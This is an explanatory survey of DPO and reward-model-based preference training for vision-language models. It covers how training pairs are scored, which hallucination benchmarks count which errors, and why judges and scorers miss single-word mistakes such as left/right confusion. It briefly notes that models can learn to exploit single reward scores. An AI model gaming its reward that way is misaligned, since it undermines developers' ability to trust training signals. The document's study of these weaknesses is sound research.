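# Reward-model-based and sentence-level DPO for vision-language models, and the fine-grained errors they leave uncorrected

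## What is preference training for a vision-language model, and what is a fine-grained error?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Preference training improves such a model using pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with one answer marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Since 2023, researchers have used DPO mainly to make models describe images more faithfully. Many of their methods rank whole answers, often using scores from a second model, while others compare or weight single sentences. Both kinds have greatly reduced the usual error rates. It is much less clear how well they correct single-word mistakes, such as a wrong colour, a wrong count or the wrong side of the body.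 Most of the evidence comes from open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Hallucinations and preference pairs

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, describe three parts that vision-language models typically share. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of visual tokens. A connecting module converts these into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written, so the model can write a phrase that fits the sentence so far but isn't based on the image.

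A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. In an early example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model described a woman with a phone on a bench, but the photograph had no bench. Models still hallucinated several generations later. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers by GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, and the checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them. Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers, because it never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) suggest that imitation also teaches the model to guess at details it cannot see, because whoever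 writes the example answers does not know what the model can make out in the image.

A preference pair supplies the missing bad example. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs for about $3,000, telling crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. The preferred answer is therefore only the better of the two and can still contain errors. In one worked example given to the crowdworkers, the preferred description of a busy street mentions a man holding an umbrella, although nobody in the photograph holds one. It was preferred because the other description contains more errors.

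Suppose the two reports in a pair describe a chest X-ray with an opacity in the lower lobe of the right lung. One reads, "Heart size is normal. There is an opacity in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion." The other is identical except that it has "left" instead of "right". It is fluent and only one word is wrong, but that error could send a doctor to the wrong lung. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, call this kind of mistake "spatial or laterality confusion". They built training pairs like this one by having GPT-4o swap the key word and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

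### From a preference to a loss

DPO rests on a simple account of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer y to a question x about an image m has a hidden score r(x, m, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x,m)=\frac{e^{r(x,m,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,m,y_w)}+e^{r(x,m,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m,y_l)\big)$$

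Here y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer, y_l is the rejected ("losing") one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance of being preferred.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a score, so that its scores reproduce the recorded choices. Then they train the vision-language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started:

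$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,m,y)\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,m)\big)$$

In this expression, π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy made before training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers close to those it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

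This maximisation has an exact solution, which was known before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,m,y)\Big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling term Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the score through the two models:

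$$r(x,m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}+\beta\log Z(x,m)$$

Z depends on the question and the image but not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share the same question and image, so Z drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in the place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

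$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\big)$$

Here r̂ is an answer's implicit reward. It equals β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the answer to the reference model's. The margin is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of β·σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows. The loss depends only on the margin, so making the rejected answer less likely lowers it just as well as making the preferred answer more likely.

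A little arithmetic shows what β does. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million, compared with the reference model. With β at 0.5 a factor of about 55 is enough, so the model can satisfy the loss while staying much closer to its starting point. The larger number is less wild than it looks, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

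$$\log\pi(y\mid x,m)=\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x,m,y_{<i})$$

When two freely written answers have a hundred tokens each, a shift of 20 can spread across many tokens, with only a small change to each. The two X-ray reports differ in a single token, and the loss has no term specific to that token.

DPO trains on pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. A person, a reward model, or a judge (a vision-language model prompted to compare or grade answers) can choose the better answer. DPO needs no reward model during training, so "reward-model-based DPO" refers to the labelling step, in which an outside scorer ranks the answers before DPO trains on the ranking.

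### The level of the score and the level of the loss

A training signal can apply to the whole answer (response-level), to a sentence or shorter segment (sentence-level), or to single tokens (token-level). Papers tend to describe a method with one of these terms, but the level at which a person or automated system scores the answers can differ from the level at which the loss acts on the model.

In Sun and colleagues' RLHF system, the reward model gives one score to the entire answer, while the reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model token by token. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard arrangement in RLHF. Plain DPO instead treats the whole response as one action, so a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against all of it.

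OPA-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, uses finer scores. GPT-4V grades each sentence of an answer for the severity of its hallucinations, and part of the loss weights tokens by these grades. All tokens in a sentence get the same weight, so if a sentence has "left" instead of "right", the correct words around the error gain as much weight as the error itself. The loss then sums the weighted tokens into one margin for the whole answer. RLHF-V uses even finer labels. Human annotators rewrite only the faulty segments, and the tokens in those segments get more weight, but the loss still compares two complete answers.

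*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SENTINEL, a method that works with sentences at both steps. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, and two object detectors check whether the objects each candidate mentions are in the image. Each preference pair consists of a clean candidate and a hallucinated one, both continuing the same text. But the detectors check only whether objects are present, so a sentence that puts a real object on the wrong side would pass as clean. Scoring smaller units of text therefore does not guarantee that the scorer can detect fine-grained errors.

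Preference pairs also vary in how much their two answers differ. In Kim and colleagues' left/right pairs, the two answers are almost identical, and the text-only version of their method trains on these pairs with an ordinary response-level DPO loss.

### Kinds of fine-grained error

A fine-grained error is a mistake confined to a few words of an otherwise sound answer. The term refers to the size of the mistake in the text and implies nothing about how much harm it does. Most of the examples below are answers by LLaVA, an early open model, that Sun and colleagues printed:

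- Object existence: the answer mentions something that is not there. Asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry, LLaVA confirmed it. The bread had no jam.
- Attribute: a real object gets a wrong property, such as its colour, shape or state. LLaVA called a yellow fire-hydrant cap red.
- Count: five oysters became three.
- Position or side: the answer puts a thing in the wrong part of the image or the body, as with the left and right lower lobe.
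- Relation: two real things stand in the wrong relation to each other. LLaVA put a yellow boat behind a white yacht when it was in front.
- Text in the image: a book called "Proverbial Philosophy" became "The Over-Soul".

Position and relation errors overlap, and different authors separate them differently. Yu and colleagues' annotations give some idea of how often each type of error occurs. Their annotators corrected the answers that Muffin, an open model from 2023, gave to 1,400 prompts, fixing an average of 2.65 segments in answers of about 64 words. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, and the rest were miscellaneous. Well over half of the corrections were therefore to something other than an object, though these proportions come from one model and one set of prompts.

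Another type of error in medicine is barely a hallucination, because the statement is true but too broad to be of much use. Kim and colleagues, for example, count it as an error when a model writes "right lung" where the reference has "right lower lobe". A test that looks for false statements will miss this.

### What the standard tests count

The oldest measure in common use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for short captions. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto a fixed list ("player" becomes "person"), and compares the result with the objects that human annotators recorded for the image. The list has 80 entries, the object categories of the photo collection MSCOCO. CHAIR comes in two versions:

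$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The caption about the woman, the phone and the bench mentions three objects, one of which is not in the image. It scores 0.33 on the first version and 1 on the second.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions of MSCOCO images. Yu and colleagues request these descriptions with eight differently worded prompts and report two rates. The response rate is the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and the mention rate is the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated.

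*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images and two parts. In the generative part, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its description and keeps those on AMBER's object list, which covers 337 types of object according to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026). AMBER computes four scores from the remaining mentions. CHAIR is the share of these mentions that the annotations do not support, and Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one such unsupported mention. Cog is the share of mentions that fall on a list of objects that are absent but that a viewer might expect in such a scene. Cover is the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions. For example, if an image has eight annotated objects and a description names four objects, one of them absent, CHAIR is 25%, Cover is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the description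 counts toward Hal.

The other numbers are hard to interpret without Cover, because a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its descriptions and the open model Qwen-VL in 23.6%. But GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects, compared with 49.4% for Qwen-VL, and a smaller share of the objects it mentioned were wrong. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, therefore want hallucination rates and coverage reported together. Not every paper does this. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), a preference-training paper, defines its AMBER measures as CHAIR, Hal and Cog, leaving out Cover.

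AMBER's other part consists of yes/no questions about existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the relation questions as covering spatial or semantic relationships between objects, but they test only whether two objects are in direct contact, not whether one is to the left or right of the other. The results still show how much an object score can miss. LLaVA-1.5, the open model on which many later DPO experiments build, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.3 on existence but only 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations.

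MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions in eight types, including attributes, counting and spatial relations. Questions about reading text fall under "others". GPT-4 grades each answer without seeing the image, using a list of object names and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that its grades for two models agreed with human judgments 94% of the time. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable at spotting hallucinations, because the written notes about each image are incomplete, so they had people identify the hallucinations instead. Their objection applies most to long answers, which contain more details that the notes don't mention. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive replies can score well. Each type has only twelve questions, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate for spatial relations by about eight percentage points.

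*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images, 181 of which human editors had altered. Many of the images are charts, tables or maps, and the edits include mirror-flips and changes to colours, objects and printed characters. Besides plain accuracy, the benchmark measures question-pair accuracy, which is stricter because it gives credit only if the model answers the same question correctly on every version of the image. GPT-4V scored 31.42% on this measure, and the other models all scored below 16%. The benchmark is a good check on whether an answer changes when the image does, but it doesn't test free description.

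| Test | Object existence | Attribute | Count | Position or side | Relation | Text in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, Object HalBench | Yes, 80 types | No | No | No | No | No |
| AMBER, descriptions | Yes, 337 types | No | No | No | No | No |
| AMBER, yes/no | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Direct contact only | No |
| MMHal-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Between objects | Yes | A few questions |
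| HallusionBench | Edited objects | Edited colours | No category of its own | Flipped images | Mostly comparisons | Yes |

None of these tests can grade the two X-ray reports, because their object lists and question sets don't cover the reports' subject. In an everyday equivalent, one description puts a dog to the left of a chair and another puts it to the right. Object HalBench and the generative part of AMBER extract the same two nouns from both descriptions and give them the same score. Wang and colleagues list "side" among the words their filter discards. A training method could therefore halve a model's Object HalBench rate without correcting any left/right errors.

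## How do methods that score whole answers build their training pairs?

Most methods that score whole answers sample several answers to the same question about the same image, score each one, keep a better one and a worse one, and run DPO on the pair. They differ mostly in the scorer. Some scorers identify exactly which words are wrong, but very little of that detail reaches DPO.

### What the recipe loses at each step

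If a photograph shows a dog to the left of a chair, and all four of a model's descriptions put the dog on the right, no pair drawn from those descriptions can teach the model that the dog is on the left. This does happen with small models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled up to eight answers per question in *MM-RLHF*, and on some hard multiple-choice questions all of the answers were wrong.

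Even when the descriptions differ, the scorer reduces each one to a single number. A description that puts the dog on the wrong side can get the same score as one that gets the chair's colour wrong, so the score can't be used to tell the two errors apart. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) argues more broadly that single scores may not capture the several qualities that make an answer good, and that models can learn to exploit them.

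Once the researchers have picked a pair, training usually uses only the order of the two scores. Suppose an image shows a dog on the left. The highest-scoring description puts the dog on the right but gets everything else correct, while the lowest-scoring one puts the dog on the left but adds a cat and a lamp that aren't there. The first becomes the preferred answer, and training favours all of it, including the dog's wrong position.

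DPO then receives two texts and a label marking the better one, but no information about which words made it better. Xiao and colleagues point out that plain DPO also tends to overfit to its training pairs, including mislabeled ones, whereas a separately trained reward model can smooth out noise in the preference data.

### Reward models and GPT-4V as graders

LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 system by Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but it is an early example of the scoring problem. Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the same kind of fine-tuned model they wanted to improve, adding a final layer that converts the internal state at the answer's last token into a score. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, which they attribute to a weak link between image and text inherited from the fine-tuned model.

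To address this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model five captions for each MSCOCO photograph and written reasons for the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions. They also deducted points for wrong choices when they knew the right one, and for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. The captions can only help with errors they contradict. Captions of everyday photographs seldom include which side things are on, so they are more useful for catching invented objects than misplaced ones.

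The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench before reinforcement learning and 94.1 after it. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) later retested the released models in *VLFeedback*. They found that the training raised the score on MMHal-Bench from 1.76 to 2.05 out of 6 but lowered the score on the perception half of MME, a general test of vision-language models, from 1,316 to 1,203.

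Li and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with grades from GPT-4V. Their project, first published as *Silkie* (2023), grew to 82,400 instructions, each with answers from at least four of twelve models. GPT-4V graded every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave written reasons. They then paired the answers, preferring the one with the higher average grade and discarding ties. DPO doesn't use the written reasons, although they could identify a wrong word.

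Averaging the grades can make the less faithful answer the preferred one. An answer graded 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it is preferred over an answer graded 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.0 but is more faithful to the image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the grades. They also found that the faithfulness grades had almost the same distribution as the helpfulness grades, and they suspect that how helpful an answer seemed influenced the judgment of its accuracy. On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people about overall quality 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. This is only weak evidence of how well it detects single wrong words.

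Training the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs produced Silkie, which gained about 7% on MME's perception tasks and 9.5% on its cognition tasks. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, even though answers grew from 22 to 27 words on average, which left more room for mistakes.

Li and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that did not use the grades. Always preferring the longest answer reduced the MME perception score from 1,439 to 1,334. Always preferring GPT-4V's own answer reduced it to 1,210, because the trained model began to write detailed replies where the test required a fixed format. Paired answers from different models differ in style as well as accuracy, and DPO cannot separate these differences.

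### Ranking captions by their fit to the image

In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) wanted a scorer that was cheaper than GPT-4V and gave continuous scores instead of whole-number grades. They used CLIP, a model trained to convert images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the image and text belong together. The similarity therefore measures how well a caption fits an image. Small open models from the MobileVLM-v2 family generated several captions for each image, and CLIP ranked them.

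The filtering rules matter as much as the ranking. Ouali and colleagues dropped captions with low similarity scores. They also dropped long captions, because CLIP was trained mainly on short texts. The two captions in a pair had to be similar in length and differ in score by more than a threshold, such as 2 points. For each image, they kept the pair with the largest difference in score.

These rules probably remove many of the pairs that would help most with fine-grained errors. Long captions have the most room for small details. Changing "left" to "right" probably changes the similarity score less than changing the caption's subject, so a pair that differs only in that word will rarely have the widest gap. CLIP is also better at detecting invented objects than wrong attributes or relations.

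Some of the pairs are still useful. In one published example, the preferred caption has one man in an orange shirt kicking a football, and the rejected caption has a group of people kicking it. In another, both captions describe computers on a desk and differ mainly in that the preferred one names the make. That pair seems to train the model to be more specific and may not correct any error. The dataset also includes 50,000 question-and-answer pairs, for which a language model wrote both a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

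Ouali and colleagues trained on 750,000 pairs. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination dropped from 36.4% to 16.6%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.8%. For the two smallest models, the share with a hallucination rose slightly, from 8.9% to 10.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 11.1% to 13.1% at 3 billion. These models' combined AMBER scores still rose because they answered the yes/no questions better.

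### Detailed human feedback, reduced to a ranking

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues collected much richer feedback. They chose about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million, covering images, videos and safety, and gathered answers from strong models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, explaining their scores and ranking the answers. Annotating one image question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. The annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers were equally poor. If all were equally good, they made a rejected answer by inserting deliberate errors, so they knew where the errors in those pairs were.

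The work produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This reward model first writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer on the basis of the critique. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the annotators' brief notes into fuller critiques. A critique can name the faulty word, and it lets people check why an answer scored badly. But the DPO stage uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, δ, which sets that pair's β:

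$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\big(1+w\,(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here β₀ is the default value of 0.1, w limits how far β can rise above it, and k controls how quickly it rises. A pair's initial weight in training is half its β. If w is 1, for example, a pair with a small gap (kδ = 0.1) has an initial weight of 0.055, and a pair with a large gap (kδ = 3) has one of 0.098. Zhang and colleagues vary the weight because they train on every pair of answers with different ranks and consider a large gap better evidence than a small one. This is a drawback for fine-grained errors, because two answers that differ in one wrong word are likely to get similar scores, and the pair then stays close to the minimum weight however serious the error.

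Conversation and safety improved much more than hallucination. For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the win rate against other models on WildVision, a test based on real user conversations, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%. Scores on three tests with high-resolution or real-world images dropped by 0.6 to 1.4 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of very high-resolution images in their data. They also write that the separate scores and written reasons remain "underutilized in current alignment algorithms".

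### Checking claims one at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that comes much closer to locating errors. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model then answers the question from the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. The score of the whole answer is

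$$S(y)=-n_{\mathrm{rej}}$$

where n_rej is the number of rejected claims. At this point the system has a list of the claims that are probably wrong, but it passes on only their number. A description with one rejected claim, that the dog is on the right, beats a description with two rejected claims about the background.

The model being trained generates both answers in a pair from the same prompt and settings but with different random seeds, so they tend to share a style. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per instruction and balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. They repeat the process four times, each time with 4,000 instructions and new answers from the updated model.

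Their experiments show that finer scoring helps even when the loss is coarse. In one comparison, human evaluators accepted a ranking if the preferred answer was at least as good as the other. They accepted 96.7% of the rankings based on separate claims, but only 66.7% when the labelling model graded whole answers. After training on the claim-based pairs, LLaVA-1.5 7B invented an object in 20.6% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 53.1% after training on the whole-answer grades.

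The results also depended on where the answers came from. When Yu and colleagues replaced the model's own preferred answers with human-corrected ones from the RLHF-V dataset, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the human versions were more accurate. They suspect the model learned superficial patterns introduced by the human versions instead of the corrections.

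In the main experiment, LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, checked the claims of LLaVA-1.5 7B. Training cut the smaller model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by about four-fifths, from 54.5% to 10.5%. Human checkers looked for hallucinations of any kind in answers to 146 prompts, and the rate they found fell by only a third, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Training evidently left many errors in place even though it removed most of the invented objects. But the two tests use different sets of prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many errors in colour, count or position remained.

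### A yes-or-no label for each answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, object to ranking answers because the best of several may still contain a hallucination, which DPO would then reinforce. They instead use a classifier, built from Qwen2-VL-7B, to estimate the probability that an answer contains any hallucination. Its input includes the image, the question, the answer and a reference answer. They trained it on 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an open language model.

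The model in training writes five answers to each prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the preferred one and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one, but only if the first is below 0.5 and the second is above it. Otherwise the method drops the prompt. This keeps hallucinations out of the preferred answers as far as the classifier can detect them, but this round can't train on prompts where the model makes the same mistake every time. An earlier round, which used reference answers as the preferred ones, could cover such prompts, but it reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 55.0% to 48.7%.

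The classifier method also weights each pair according to the current DPO margin, d:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{d})(1+\nu e^{-d})}+\frac{2}{\nu+1},\qquad \nu=3$$

The first term is the probability that the two answers are equally good, taken from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The weight is 1 when the margin is zero, about 0.75 when it is 2 or −2, and close to 0.5 when it is very large in either direction. Pairs that the model has already learned therefore count for less. Pairs that it ranks strongly in the wrong order also count for less, because some of them may have wrong labels. The formula doesn't distinguish bad labels from real errors that are hard to correct, and it applies the same weight to every word in the answer.

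Most of the improvement came from the choice of pairs. With all other settings equal, training on the model's own clean answers in the second round gave a hallucination rate of 13.7% on Object HalBench, compared with 24.3% for training on reference answers. Adding the weights lowered the rate to 12.3%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 61% to 30%.

| Method | Scorer | Training data | Base model | Main reported gain |
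|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | Reward model with captions | 10,000 human comparisons, then 72,000 prompts for reinforcement learning | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B and 13B | LLaVA-Bench: 86.3 to 94.1 (7B) |
| VLFeedback, Li and colleagues | Average of three GPT-4V grades | 399,400 pairs | Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception: 1,439 to 1,540 |
| CLIP-DPO, Ouali and colleagues | Image-text similarity | 750,000 pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B, MobileVLM-v2 | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination: 36.4% to 16.6% (LLaVA) |
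| MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues | Human ranking, plus a reward model for weights | Over 120,000 pairs | LLaVA-OneVision 7B and two smaller models | WildVision win rate: 15.2% to 37.2% (7B) |
| RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues | Number of rejected claims | 16,000 instructions, up to two pairs each | LLaVA-1.5 7B, OmniLMM 12B | Object HalBench rate: 54.5% to 10.5% (7B) |
| Classifier method, Yu and colleagues | Hallucination classifier | 6,400 pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B | Object HalBench rate: 55.0% to 12.3% (7B) |

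The base models, tests and aims differ too much for the table to rank the methods, but it suggests that the source of the pairs matters more than their number. The classifier method took its answers from the model being trained. It used about a twentieth as many pairs as MM-RLHF and reduced invented objects far more. However, MM-RLHF was designed for general improvement and started from a newer model.

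### What newer open models do at this stage

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that leading vision-language models seldom went through a rigorous preference stage and typically stopped after fine-tuning on example answers. Some newer models add reinforcement learning. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists three stages for Alibaba's open model family: fine-tuning on about 1.2 million examples, training smaller models on the text outputs of a stronger one, and reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics, reading text in images, locating objects and following instructions. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) lists fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for a 10-billion-parameter model. Neither report lists a DPO stage, but two model families are a small sample, and other developers may still use DPO.

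This newer kind of training still uses whole-answer scores. The Qwen team filters the example answers for fine-tuning with reward models that score correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, with particular attention to whether an answer uses the image accurately. But it also teaches fine-grained skills directly during pre-training, using counting exercises and descriptions of spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of a laptop. The DPO results above come mostly from LLaVA-1.5 and other models of 2023 and 2024, so it is hard to say how much response-level DPO would add to a model pre-trained this way.

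## Can the scorers see the errors they are meant to catch?

Scorers often can't see these errors. Judges tend to pick the more detailed of two answers, even when the image contradicts it. In a 2026 test, judges compared an answer with a copy containing one planted error. The strongest judge reliably picked the original in about two-thirds of cases, while small open judges performed close to chance.

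### The benchmarks for judges

A benchmark for judges consists of pairs of answers, where people have determined which answer in each pair is better. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer, so guessing gives 50%.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models as judges on 1,250 pairs of answers. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 65.8% of the pairs, and the large open model Qwen2-VL-72B did so in only 39.5%. Li and colleagues report error rates above 67% on pairs that depend on whether an object is present or on recognising what the image shows, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning pairs. They conclude that perception is the judges' main weakness.

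The comparison between perception and reasoning isn't quite fair, because most of the perception pairs come from a pool that four small models had all judged wrongly, while the reasoning pairs weren't filtered this way. The filter also explains how accuracy can fall so far below 50%. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%. VL-RewardBench therefore shows that small and large judges can miss the same perceptual errors, but not how common such errors are. It also has no separate figure for left/right errors, which it groups with misread text and misidentified scenes and faces.

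*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests judges on 5,211 pairs of answers, covering topics from visual questions to coding and safety. The best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72%. The top score was 87% on visual questions with short answers. Top scores were lower for telling a correct long answer from an incorrect one, which is much closer to what DPO labelling requires: 74% on knowledge questions, 69% on maths, and 63.5% on long captions and general instructions. A wrong fact is probably easier to notice when it is the whole answer than when it is in the middle of a paragraph.

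Even the 63.5% is weak evidence of how well scorers detect single wrong words. Yasunaga and colleagues told their annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, so a long caption with one wrong colour could count as correct. This instruction raised the rate of unanimous agreement from 61% to 75%.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that the strongest model scores 75 to 80% on the successor benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, while people score above 90%. That benchmark also covers image editing and answers that mix text with pictures, so its scores measure more than the ability to check a description against a photograph.

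### Detail beats accuracy

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested the same six judges with and without the image on VL-RewardBench and on the larger MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 7,756 pairs. Showing the image raised accuracy by at most 4 points on VL-RewardBench and by less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where two of the judges did slightly worse with the image.

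To find out what influenced the judges, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. In a check of 200 pairs, people agreed with more than 90% of its picks. Zou and colleagues then split the pairs by whether human annotators had preferred the more or the less informative answer. The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

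| Judge | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% |

Zou and colleagues call the gap between the last two columns informativeness bias. GPT-4o's gap is 59 points, and its accuracy in the last column is far worse than guessing. Overall accuracy hides the problem because the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of the pairs. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

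Judging instructions commonly ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following its instructions. But the human annotators used the same criteria and still rejected the more detailed answer in these cases.

A preference for long answers explains only part of the bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, adding no new information, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Across the four judges and two benchmarks tested, 26 to 45.5 points of bias remained.

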